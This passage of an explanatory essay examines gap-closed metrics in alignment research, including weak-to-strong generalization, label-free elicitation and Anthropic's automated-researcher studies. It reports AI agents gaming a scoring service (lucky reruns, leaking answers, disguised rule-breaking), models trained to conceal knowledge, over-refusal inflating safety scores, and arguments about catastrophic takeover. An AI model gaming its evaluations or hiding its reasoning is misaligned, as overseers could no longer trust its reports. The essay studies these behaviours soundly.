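3. The team scores the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model against correct test answers.
4. It uses those scores to decide which methods to develop further.
5. For some results, it stops training where the student's score on the correct answers peaks.

Human supervisors would supply the weak labels themselves, so they would not need the training in step 1. But the small model still had a slight advantage over them, because it learned from questions as hard as the test questions, with the answers provided. People supervising a superhuman model would have no such practice.

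The team accepts in a footnote that these labels would be missing for superhuman tasks. The same footnote says that they scored students against correct answers many times while developing their methods, so they held back GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks to guard against choosing a method that happens to suit particular test questions. (Repeated scoring can also leak the answers, and AI agents have since gamed a scoring service.) But the team still needed correct answers to develop the methods on the other tasks.

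"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" says that early stopping on ground truth "cheats", because it uses the correct answers to decide when to stop training. This added 15 percentage points to PGR on language tasks. A developer without correct answers could have gained about 5 of those points by stopping where the student best matched the weak labels. On reward modelling, early stopping on ground truth combined with generative finetuning reached a PGR of about 30% to 40%, compared with 10% for plain training.

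Stopping training at the wrong point can erase the whole gain. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a theoretical study, reports experiments in which accuracy often fell after an early phase and settled near or below the weak supervisor's level. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) proposes a way to choose the stopping point from the training run alone. Weak supervision would be a hard test for this method, because Burns and colleagues note that their supervisors' errors depend on the question and are much harder to handle than uniform noise. Another option is a training method that depends less on when training stops, such as the confidence loss. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, using the correct answers to choose the stopping point raised PGR by about 15 points with plain training, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss.

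The other gap-closed fractions differ in how much they depend on correct answers:

| Metric | What the correct answers are for | Computable in the target setting? |
|---|---|---|
| PGR | Training two of the models, scoring all three, choosing methods | No |
| Sandwiching | Scoring the non-experts and the experts | No |
| Share of a benchmark's shortfall removed | Scoring the model before and after | No |
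| Faithfulness | At most, choosing which two answers to compare | Yes |
| Loss recovered | Only the next words of a text, which any document supplies | Yes |

Interpretability scores can be calculated even where the right answers are unknown, because their ceiling is the network's own behaviour, which researchers can always observe. For example, researchers can measure how strongly a circuit favours the network's own answer over an alternative. This shows how well the circuit replicates the network, not whether the network is correct. A good circuit could still help indirectly, for example by revealing that a model predicts its supervisor's opinion instead of working out the answer, which is a reason to distrust the model even if nobody knows the right answer. Researchers would have to interpret the circuit to learn this, because the percentage would be the same either way.

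### Does a missing answer key rule out trust?

Critics of these metrics can claim that nobody can compute PGR in the target setting. This is true by definition, because the target setting is one where people have no reliable answers to score against.

The other claim is that nobody can trust a method there if researchers have validated it only on tasks with known answers. This doesn't follow from the definition. Doctors validate a blood test on patients who also have a biopsy, then use it on patients who never have one. To rule out the same reasoning in alignment, a critic needs four premises:

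1. The target tasks differ from the validation tasks in ways that affect whether the method works.
2. Researchers can't build a test that has known answers and also includes those differences.
3. Nothing that they can measure without correct answers would show whether the method is working.
4. Nobody understands why the method works well enough to predict that it will work on the target tasks.

There are good reasons to accept the first premise. Imitation and pretraining leakage are two plausible differences, and recent tests have found others that matter. If the premise were false, ordinary statistics would apply, and a method that succeeded on all 22 language datasets would have a failure rate below about 13% with 95% confidence. But that bound assumes the next task is a random draw from the same pool, and nobody thinks that is true of supervising a superhuman model.

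The second premise is too strong. Researchers can often build a difference into a test once they have identified it, as Burns and colleagues did when they put the supervisor's answers into the prompts. But they can't test for differences that nobody has thought of.

Existing theory doesn't refute the fourth premise, because the theory's guarantees depend on assumptions that people can't check without knowing the right answers. The misfit theorem, for instance, assumes that the strong model can represent the true function. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) makes different assumptions and finds that training on weak labels doesn't converge on the truth even with unlimited data.

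The evidence therefore doesn't show that such methods can never be trusted. The weaker claim that current validation doesn't yet justify trust seems right for now, since it requires only that the first premise holds and that there is no good answer to the other three. How long it stays right depends largely on the third premise, so it matters what researchers can measure without labels.

### Predicting the result from representations

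Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, try to predict how well a student will do without using any labels for the task. They treat fine-tuning as fitting a linear function to a model's internal representations. In their theory, a supervisor's mistake harms the student only if the student's main representations can express it. The average squared difference between the predictions of the student and the ceiling model is then approximately

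$$\left\lVert P_s\,(I-P_w)\,\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\,y \right\rVert^2$$

Here *y* is the list of correct labels for *n* examples. *P_w* keeps the part of a set of labels that the weak model can learn, and *P_s* keeps the part that the strong model can learn. *P_s*(*I* − *P_w*) therefore picks out what only the strong model can learn. In a simple example, the weak model's error is 0.4, the ceiling model's is close to zero, and the student's is 0.16, which gives a PGR of 60%.

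A developer would have every part of the formula except the labels. Xue and colleagues replaced them with the worst case over all possible labels, which leaves a number that depends only on the two models and the inputs. To test this number, they kept the strong model the same and varied the supervisor. A lower number went with a lower student error when 150 small models supervised predictions about molecules, when 22 embedding models supervised moral judgements, and when 28 small language models supervised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-7B.

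In the Qwen-7B experiment, the team tuned the metric's settings separately for each dataset and reported the best result. Choosing the best settings requires knowing the students' true errors, so a developer without labels would have to guess. Even the worst settings the team tried, though, gave a correlation of about 0.6.

A more basic limitation is that the metric ranks supervisors for one student but doesn't estimate PGR itself. It also takes the same value for every labelling of the same texts. If one set of labels records whether each statement is true and another records whether most people believe it, the metric can't show which set the student has learned.

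Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that some of this missing information cannot be recovered from unlabelled data. In their example, two possible worlds have the same inputs, supervisor's answers and student's answers, and differ only in the right answers. Each question has three hidden features, *u*, *z* and *v*, which are independently +1 or −1, and the student can represent only *u* and *z*. The PGR values below follow from the example's definitions.

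| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | ½*u* + *v* | −½*u* − *v* |
| Supervisor's answer | 2*u* + *z* + *v* | 2*u* + *z* + *v* |
| Student's answer | 2*u* + *z* | 2*u* + *z* |
| Supervisor's squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Ceiling model's squared error | 1 | 1 |
| PGR | −44% | 29% |

The student drops the part of the supervisor's answer that depends on *v*. That part was correct in World A and wrong in World B. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two worlds, so no procedure using only such data can reliably determine whether the student improved on its supervisor. The supervisor in this example is very poor (always answering zero would be more accurate), but the same ambiguity can arise with a good supervisor.

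The theorem covers linear learners and squared error, and fine-tuning a whole language model is not linear. It still shows that prediction without labels needs some assumption about the truth. Li and Cai find that knowing how the supervisors were trained can supply some of the missing information.

### Models trained to give false answers

Another approach is to deliberately train models to give false answers to questions whose true answers the researchers know. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The resulting 96 models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, for example, models with "Bob" in the prompt accept a sum if its first digit is one too high.

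The team trained linear probes on easy questions, whose answers a person could verify, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on hard questions with Bob in the prompt. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a true statement a higher score than a false one. The floor was a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling was a probe trained on correct labels with Alice in the prompt. The floor averaged 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best kind of probe 0.79, so that probe recovered 75% of the gap. When the training questions weren't limited to easy ones, it recovered 89%.

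This is useful evidence that validation can sometimes transfer. The probes needed no labels for the hard questions or for any question with Bob in the prompt, and the rule for choosing which network layer to probe used only the easy questions.

Two other kinds of probe don't need labels for training. They recovered 54% of the gap when trained on the easy Alice questions, but only 15% and 36% when trained on all the questions, which is how their inventors meant them to be used. Even then, the researchers used correct labels to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true".

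The method was also sensitive to prompt wording. With one base model, Mistral 7B, varying the form of the prompts lowered average PGR from 63% to 41%, and lowered one label-free probe's PGR from 67% to about −1%. On questions about who wrote a book, the floor and ceiling were almost equal, so PGR ranged from −2,380% to 538%.

The truth may be unusually easy to recover from models that learned Bob's mistakes, because those mistakes follow simple rules and the models learned them in a short fine-tuning run. A probe trained on correct labels with Bob in the prompt recovered 98% of the gap, so the truth was still almost fully available inside the network. A model that learned over a long training run to give the answers people expect might not represent the truth as separately from those answers.

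In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied a more active form of concealment. They trained models to use a piece of information, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. An AI auditor then tried to work out the secret. The most effective techniques involved writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue. The researchers could score every attempt because they had planted the secrets.

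### Can consistency replace labels?

Burns and colleagues suggested that the right answers might have properties that researchers can check without knowing the answers. One is consistency, which means that if a model judges a statement true, it should judge its negation false.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method based on this idea, internal coherence maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. Labelling everything "true" would make each label very easy to predict, so the search also enforces simple rules, such as that two different answers to the same question can't both be right. It starts from a few random labels, usually eight, then adds and revises labels one at a time. The researchers then fine-tune the model on these labels.

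| Task | ICM | Training on correct labels | Gap closed, floor of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 96% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 97% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 97% |

An older consistency method closed 60% of the gap on the maths task and 31% on misconceptions. The gender task is the closest of the three to the target setting, because human annotators got only 60% right. Their labels would have been a poor guide, and ICM didn't use them.

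The team also used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human preference labels. On average, it matched an assistant trained with Anthropic's production labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. In an earlier version of the work, Anthropic reported that a similar assistant, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, won 60% of comparisons. In both cases the judge was another of the company's reward models, so the results measure agreement with that judge, not with an independent answer key.

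ICM can't find a concept that the model doesn't already associate with the task. When the researchers pretended to prefer poems that mention the sun and asked which poem in each pair was better, ICM did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this condition, that such methods succeed if the model's prior expectations already approximate the data well. Checking that condition on a task beyond human ability would require the correct answers, which ICM was meant to make unnecessary.

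Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual benchmarks overstate how well these methods work. They tested several kinds of probe and a method related to ICM that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back into its prompts. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, had found that this method's labels are about as accurate as ICM's.

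The new tests contained three difficulties that real tasks are likely to have. The first was that a feature other than truth stood out. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. With extra punctuation, most lost less than 5. On political statements, the researchers asked for factual correctness, but nearly every method's labels matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts.

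The second difficulty was a lopsided training set. Researchers looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples, and they can't balance harmless and malicious examples without labels. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them got above 0.75 AUROC at separating safe from malicious commands. A probe trained on a different, easy task with known answers reached 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter one.

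The last difficulty was questions with no factual answer. The team mixed maths solutions with statements about what governments should do. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, but every method's confidence was about as high on the political opinions as on the maths.

Combining several probes, or adding easy labelled examples, helped in some cases but not reliably. The tests didn't include ICM or any weak-to-strong training, so those may do better. But there is no obvious reason to expect ICM to avoid this problem. Labels based on political leaning can be just as consistent and predictable as labels based on truth, so ICM's search could reach a high score with labels for the wrong concept.

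In these experiments too, Canavan and colleagues used correct answers to choose which layer of the network to probe, to decide which direction meant "true", and to score everything. They warn that without such answers, a method's weakness "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically."

### A few checked answers, and answers that arrive later

On some tasks, people can verify a small number of answers, but only at great expense. Li and Cai show that clean labels can settle what unlabelled data leaves open, and that the number of labels needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many differences remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation.

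For yes-or-no questions, a simple calculation shows where to spend the effort. The student and the supervisor can differ in accuracy only because of the questions on which they disagree, and on each of those exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on a share *D* of the questions and the student is right on a share *r* of those, then

$$\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy} = D\,(2r-1)$$

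If the student and its supervisor disagree on 20% of questions, and experts check 50 of those disagreements and side with the student on 35, the student's estimated gain in accuracy over the supervisor is 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.6 points. Checking 50 questions chosen at random from the full set would give a standard error of about 6 points.

This gives the numerator of PGR (the student's gain over its supervisor) but not the denominator (the gap between the supervisor and a ceiling model), because training a ceiling model requires correct labels. It can still set a minimum for PGR. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the gap can be at most 30 points, so a gain of 8 points closes at least about 27% of it.

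Other unknown answers become known with time. For example, researchers could train a strong model on a weak model's forecasts of which drug trials will succeed, then score the strong model's forecasts when the trials end. They could train the ceiling model on the results of past trials. Nobody can grade the forecasts when the models make them. The outcomes also can't be in the pretraining data, which removes one of the doubts about the 2023 results.

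Such experiments are slow, and developers may have replaced the model before the results come in. They also cover only questions whose answers later become known. For example, no outcome will reveal a backdoor in a program if nobody triggers it. But researchers could use delayed answers to test the label-free methods, by recording what each method predicts and comparing it with the PGR they measure once the outcomes are known.

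## What happens when researchers optimise the number itself?

When correct answers are available, a computer can score every attempt, so AI agents can propose a training method, test it, read the score and try again hundreds of times. In two Anthropic studies from 2026, agents did this with the fraction of the gap closed as the score, and some of the results were very high. The studies also tested how meaningful those scores were after so much optimisation.

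### From 23% to 97%

In April, Wen and colleagues gave agents the weak-to-strong problem, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. Two of the researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat replies after a week of tuning, and this was the score for the agents to beat.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the task for five days, or 800 hours in total. Each copy had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and they shared findings and code on a forum. The workspaces contained no correct labels, but the agents could submit predictions without limit to a scoring service, which returned a PGR each time. The best method reached 0.97, and the search cost about $18,000. When the agents had no separate starting directions, they settled on similar ideas and reached just under 0.7, almost three times the human result.

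One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, works roughly like this:

1. Search the student's activations for a direction that gives the opposite verdict when the two replies swap places. This takes no labels, but it doesn't show which end of the direction means "better", so the supervisor's labels settle that.
2. Train the student mostly on examples where this verdict agrees with the supervisor.
3. Make small random changes to the student's weights, and move towards those that make its preferences more confident and less dependent on the order of the replies.
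4. Repeat with 16 random seeds and average the results.

Much of the signal here comes from the student's own consistency. Wen and colleagues allowed this because they aimed to draw out what the student can do, but it makes a PGR of 0.93 weaker evidence of how much a weak supervisor can teach. Like other consistency methods, the method may also find a concept other than the intended one. Averaging 16 models tends to raise accuracy by itself, so if the ceiling was a single model, some of the recovered gap came from averaging.

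### Transfer to other tasks and a larger model

The researchers tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and computer code, adjusting the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code, which was still twice the best human-tuned result on code. The other method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse than its supervisor on code. This second method relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

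Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The full write-up identifies it as a method that had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, so the trial doesn't show whether the 0.97 method would have worked. Anthropic's own summary instead calls it the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method's effect had vanished in production. The researchers tried only one simple way of asking for Sonnet 4's preferences, and they suspect it drew them out badly.

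### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to raise PGR without solving the problem. Some exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data that revealed answers without the supervisor's help. One checked the code directly instead of learning to judge it. Others kept the highest-scoring of many random runs, or used the scoring service's replies to work out a few correct answers.

The team disqualified the entries it caught. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

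A common safeguard is to test a method on questions from a different source. This failed for mathematics and code because the new questions also contained the patterns that gave away the answers. The researchers therefore used only the chat task for the search, and they recommend testing every method that agents discover on entirely new datasets.

### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen and colleagues moved from weak supervision to ten specific kinds of bad behaviour. Their metric, safety headroom closed, is the fraction of the gap closed between the model's score before the new training and a perfect score. Teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks.

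Each method got about half an hour of training on one GPU. Methods couldn't use benchmark data or learn from a stronger model, and the team rejected any that significantly lowered scores on general knowledge, school maths or following instructions.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
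| Deception | States something it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
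| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The rows involve five different models with different starting scores, so they don't show which failures are easiest to fix. A small gain on one benchmark can also pull down the overall result. On sycophancy, the winning method closed 68% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33% on another. The geometric mean was 26%, so it must have closed only about 8% on the third.

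The team then tested the methods on benchmarks the agents had never seen. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures. For further tests, the team picked whichever of the leading methods did best on the unseen benchmark. They applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. They also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test. The trained models did better in almost every audit.

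For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea, and the team implemented the ideas for them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On jailbreaks, for example, the agents closed 67% of the headroom and the best human idea closed 10%.

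But the humans never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The comparison shows the advantage of making many attempts with feedback, but it doesn't show how well the same researchers would have done with 150 attempts each. Starting agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

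A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. In ten, it imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight, it tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules (some cases overlapped). One lucky rerun reached the top three for the failure it targeted, but none of the flagged methods became a reported result. The 2.4% covers only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the researchers note that these agents weren't trying hard to evade it.

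One version of the paper has "Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures" in its title and says that general capability is preserved. The narrower wording of the other version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), fits the evidence better. It omits "reliably", limits the claim to well-characterised failures and says that the methods "largely" preserve capability.

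### A checkpoint at 65% and a released model at 72%

Chen and colleagues also tried a case closer to how a developer might use such agents. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions over about 60 hours, and an audit covering all ten failures scored each one.

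A chart in the paper plots the share of the safety gap that each attempt closed, with the early checkpoint at 0% and a perfect audit result at 100%. The best attempt reached 65% with about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, is at 72%. If the released model counted as 100% instead, the best attempt would have closed about 90% of the gap.

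The checkpoint had already received alignment training, and the chart includes the effect of that training in the baseline. The result therefore doesn't show that 2,400 examples can account for nine-tenths of a model's alignment. The 65% is also the best of many attempts to improve this particular audit score, whereas in the main experiments the audit was a fresh test that played no part in choosing a method. Chen and colleagues write that the result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment.

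The comparison does show that a somewhat weaker model, searching with few resources, can get close to the production result on ten failures that people know how to measure. The released model itself leaves 28% of the gap open.

### When is a higher number progress?

Choosing the best of many noisy scores exaggerates progress even if nobody cheats. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The top-scoring method will look about 10 points better than it is. A new test of that method removes this bias, as long as the researchers don't use the new score to choose again.

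Testing on a single new benchmark may not be enough to show that a method generalises, though. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents optimise a single prompt injection benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the headroom there, but only 2% and −12% on two others. On InjecAgent, the benchmark that the main study held back to test generalisation, it closed 69%. A researcher who had tested only on InjecAgent would have concluded that the method generalised well.

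The team repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three groups of agents, each optimising a different benchmark. All three groups raised their scores on their own benchmark, but their winning methods barely changed the average score on benchmarks the agents hadn't seen.

For two failures, the researchers audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the agents' rankings, and the results differed again. Audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

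| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About halfway up | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The top-ranked methods did only slightly better, if at all, in the audit than those in the middle of the ranking. The lowest-ranked method for reducing deception had made some progress on every benchmark but did worse than the untrained model in the audit. With only four methods per failure, Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the benchmarks had stopped being informative, the small models had reached their limit, or the gains were slowing down.

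If the gap-closed formula is applied to the audit scores, with 1 as the ceiling, the prompt injection winner closed 86% of the gap, compared with 79% on its benchmarks. The deception winner closed 28%, compared with 82% on its benchmarks. Similar benchmark results therefore accompanied very different behaviour in open-ended conversations.

A model can also improve its safety score by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, agents tried to reduce ten failures at once, and the team rejected any method that significantly increased refusals of harmless requests. The highest-scoring attempt closed 48% of the gap but failed this check. The best attempt that passed closed 22%.

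Even the accepted winner was right at the limit for refusals. This is to be expected, because a search that rewards safety scores and limits side effects tends to use up whatever the limit allows. Such a search places no limit on side effects that nobody measures.

### Safetywashing

A safety score can also rise because models have become more capable in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use that word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They proposed a simple way to check for it:

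1. Collect many models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks.
2. Find the weighted combination of these scores that best captures how the models differ (the first principal component), and use it as a capability score.
3. Rank the models by capability and by a safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. MT-Bench, which measures how well chatbots' answers match human preferences, had a 79% correlation with a combined capability score. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, although the comparison is a little unfair because a combined score is less noisy than a single benchmark. A low correlation shows only that a safety benchmark measures something other than capability, not that it is good.

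Gap-closed fractions give some protection because researchers can compare methods on the same models, but that protection disappears when the models change. On the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, PGR rose with the student's size under the same training method, so a higher PGR with a newer student may not mean that supervision has improved. The capability check in the August study rejects methods that make a model less capable, but it would pass a method that made a model better at reading, and such a method might also raise the model's hallucination score.

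Later studies found that the link with capability varies. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, models classify records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model classified correctly had a correlation of only 0.16. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared when the researchers looked at 18 models.

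They also found that a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.69, a higher score than five of the 21 models with valid results. The lowest-scoring model got 0.30. If developers trained it to call every record unsafe, it would close 56% of the gap to a perfect score while losing whatever ability it had to tell safe records from unsafe ones.

On other benchmarks, more capable models are little safer, or even less safe. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, scores capability and harm avoidance separately. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on harm avoidance. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks and cites several on which more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more. One reason to expect this, given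 in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), is that a more capable model can do harm that a weaker one can't, such as helping to design a weapon.

Ren and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation with capability for every new safety benchmark. The later results support this, because the correlation is hard to guess from what a benchmark is supposed to measure.

### Who designs the metrics?

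Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. People would then find metrics that agents can optimise without overfitting, and the agents would do the rest of the research. Wen and colleagues also hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let researchers train agents for work that a computer can't score.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more pessimistic. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone. Researchers can't put an advanced AI in a position to cause serious harm just to see what it does, so they have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results mean for the real situation. Human judgement is unreliable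 on such questions, and there are no known answers to check it against.

On this view, designing a good metric is itself one of the tasks that people can't supervise well. Bowkis and colleagues give PGR as an example of a metric that people invented and agents now optimise. They expect agents to invent metrics too, and a flaw in one would spread to all the research that optimises it. Agents' errors may also be harder to catch than human ones. If training rewards work that reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

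Results from several tests are also hard to combine, because the tests may share a flaw. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, all three will pass it 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance of a shared flaw that makes them all pass it, all three will pass it about 5% of the time. The August study has some of this risk, since Claude models invented the methods and reviewed them for cheating, and a Claude model also judged the audits in the table above.

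Chen and colleagues answer part of the argument. They chose failures that already have benchmarks, so researchers can use a score fixed in advance to decide whether a method works, without judging the agent's reasoning. This is a fair reply for those failures, but someone still has to choose the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues found that this choice affects how well a method generalises in ways that are "hard to foresee".

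As Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, scientists usually correct bad judgements through further experiments. In both Anthropic studies, for example, the researchers could keep running new tests on small models until they found the gaming and the narrow methods. With a highly capable model, researchers might not discover an error in their judgement until after the model's release, when it could be too late to correct.

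Both groups suggest experiments that could make the disagreement more concrete. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training cutoff, so the answers are known but the agents haven't seen them. They also want one team to hide errors in a collection of papers and another to look for them with AI help. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict which new failures the next generation of a model will have, and checking its predictions against past generations.

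## Does partial success count if alignment must succeed completely?

A developer who releases a model with 20% of a gap still open is relying on people to survive, and then correct, any failures that result. Some researchers expect that people will be unable to do this once AI systems are capable enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for this view in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly anything a person can.) A month later Nate Soares, also of MIRI, went through other researchers' plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. Neither of them numbers the steps, but together the essays support this argument:

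1. A single failure of a sufficiently capable system may be irreversible.
2. Such a system, or the pressure of its training, will find the cases that a method misses.
3. A method is therefore worth little until it is close to complete.
4. A percentage on a proxy doesn't show how close it is.

Yudkowsky argues that alignment must work on the "first critical try", because people can learn a lot from weaker systems but not from a mistake that kills everyone. He expects that ordinary science would solve alignment if people had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

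The missed cases can arise in several ways. Training a model against a detector of bad thoughts rewards both better thoughts and bad thoughts that the detector misses. Training it on human ratings rewards it for exploiting the raters' systematic errors. A capable system could also behave well because it recognises a test. Greater capability also gives it options that no earlier test included.

For the last step, Soares imagines scientists scanning mammals' brains as they evolve. They decode most of the visual cortex, and their tools keep working up to the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the tools are of little use. A chart of "visual cortex decoded" would have looked excellent until that point. Soares considers progress in interpretability useful but "consistent with never hitting the more ambitious targets."

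Yudkowsky asks for less than complete success. He would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He also thinks that anyone who got the risk of extinction clearly below certainty could probably get it under 5% with slightly more effort. In his view, most of the reduction in risk comes from a short stretch of work near the end.

### A thousand decisions

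Simple arithmetic can produce such a curve. If a system makes *n* independent decisions and each has a probability *r* of going wrong, the chance that none goes wrong is

$$P = (1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn}$$

The table starts from a failure rate of 10% and treats a rate of zero as the ceiling.

| Failure rate | Gap closed | Chance of 1,000 decisions without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | Practically zero |
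| 1% | 90% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 0.001% | 99.99% | 99% |

Cutting the failure rate from 10% to 1% closes 90% of the gap, but the chance of making all 1,000 decisions without a failure is then only about one in 23,000. Raising that chance to 50% requires closing 99.3% of the gap, and raising it to 99% requires a failure rate of about 0.001%.

In 2021, the mathematician Terence Tao proposed a more convenient unit for such cases, "nines of safety". A 90% chance of safety is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so the number of nines is −log₁₀ *r*, where *r* is the failure rate. Every tenfold cut in the failure rate adds one nine, and taking the same risk 1,000 times removes about three. A developer who wants two nines over 1,000 decisions therefore needs five nines for each decision. Perfect safety would be infinitely many nines, so the scale has no finite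 maximum.

Partial methods can also add up. A safeguard that catches 90% of the failures that get past the previous ones adds a nine of reliability, so four such safeguards would reduce a failure rate of 10% to 0.001%. But safeguards can share a flaw. If a shared flaw lets 1% of the original failures past all four, the chance of making 1,000 decisions without a failure is 36% instead of 99%.

Computer security has a harsher standard. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", has argued that 99% is a failing grade for a defence against it, because attackers can keep trying until they find the other 1%. An attacker with 500 independent attempts has a 99.3% chance of getting past a filter that stops 99% of attempts. Someone who learns from each failure would need fewer attempts, and if they publish the attack that worked, the filter's average over all possible attacks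 hardly matters.

### When partial progress counts in full

The steep curve depends on the system making many decisions and on any failure being fatal. With ten decisions instead of 1,000, cutting the failure rate per decision from 10% to 1% raises the chance of no failure from 35% to 90%, which is most of the possible improvement.

The second assumption matters even more. Suppose people can recover from all but one failure in 10,000. At a failure rate of 10%, 1,000 decisions lead to 100 failures and a 1% chance of catastrophe. At a rate of 1%, they lead to ten failures and a 0.1% chance. Closing 90% of the gap now removes 90% of the risk, which is how most readers would understand the percentage.

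The two cases differ in the expected number of unrecoverable failures. If that number is well below one, the risk of catastrophe falls in proportion to the failure rate. If it is far above one, catastrophe stays almost certain until the method prevents nearly all of these failures. So people who disagree about whether partial progress counts may agree on the mathematics but disagree about how often a capable system will do something irreversible.

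### Failures that an average hides

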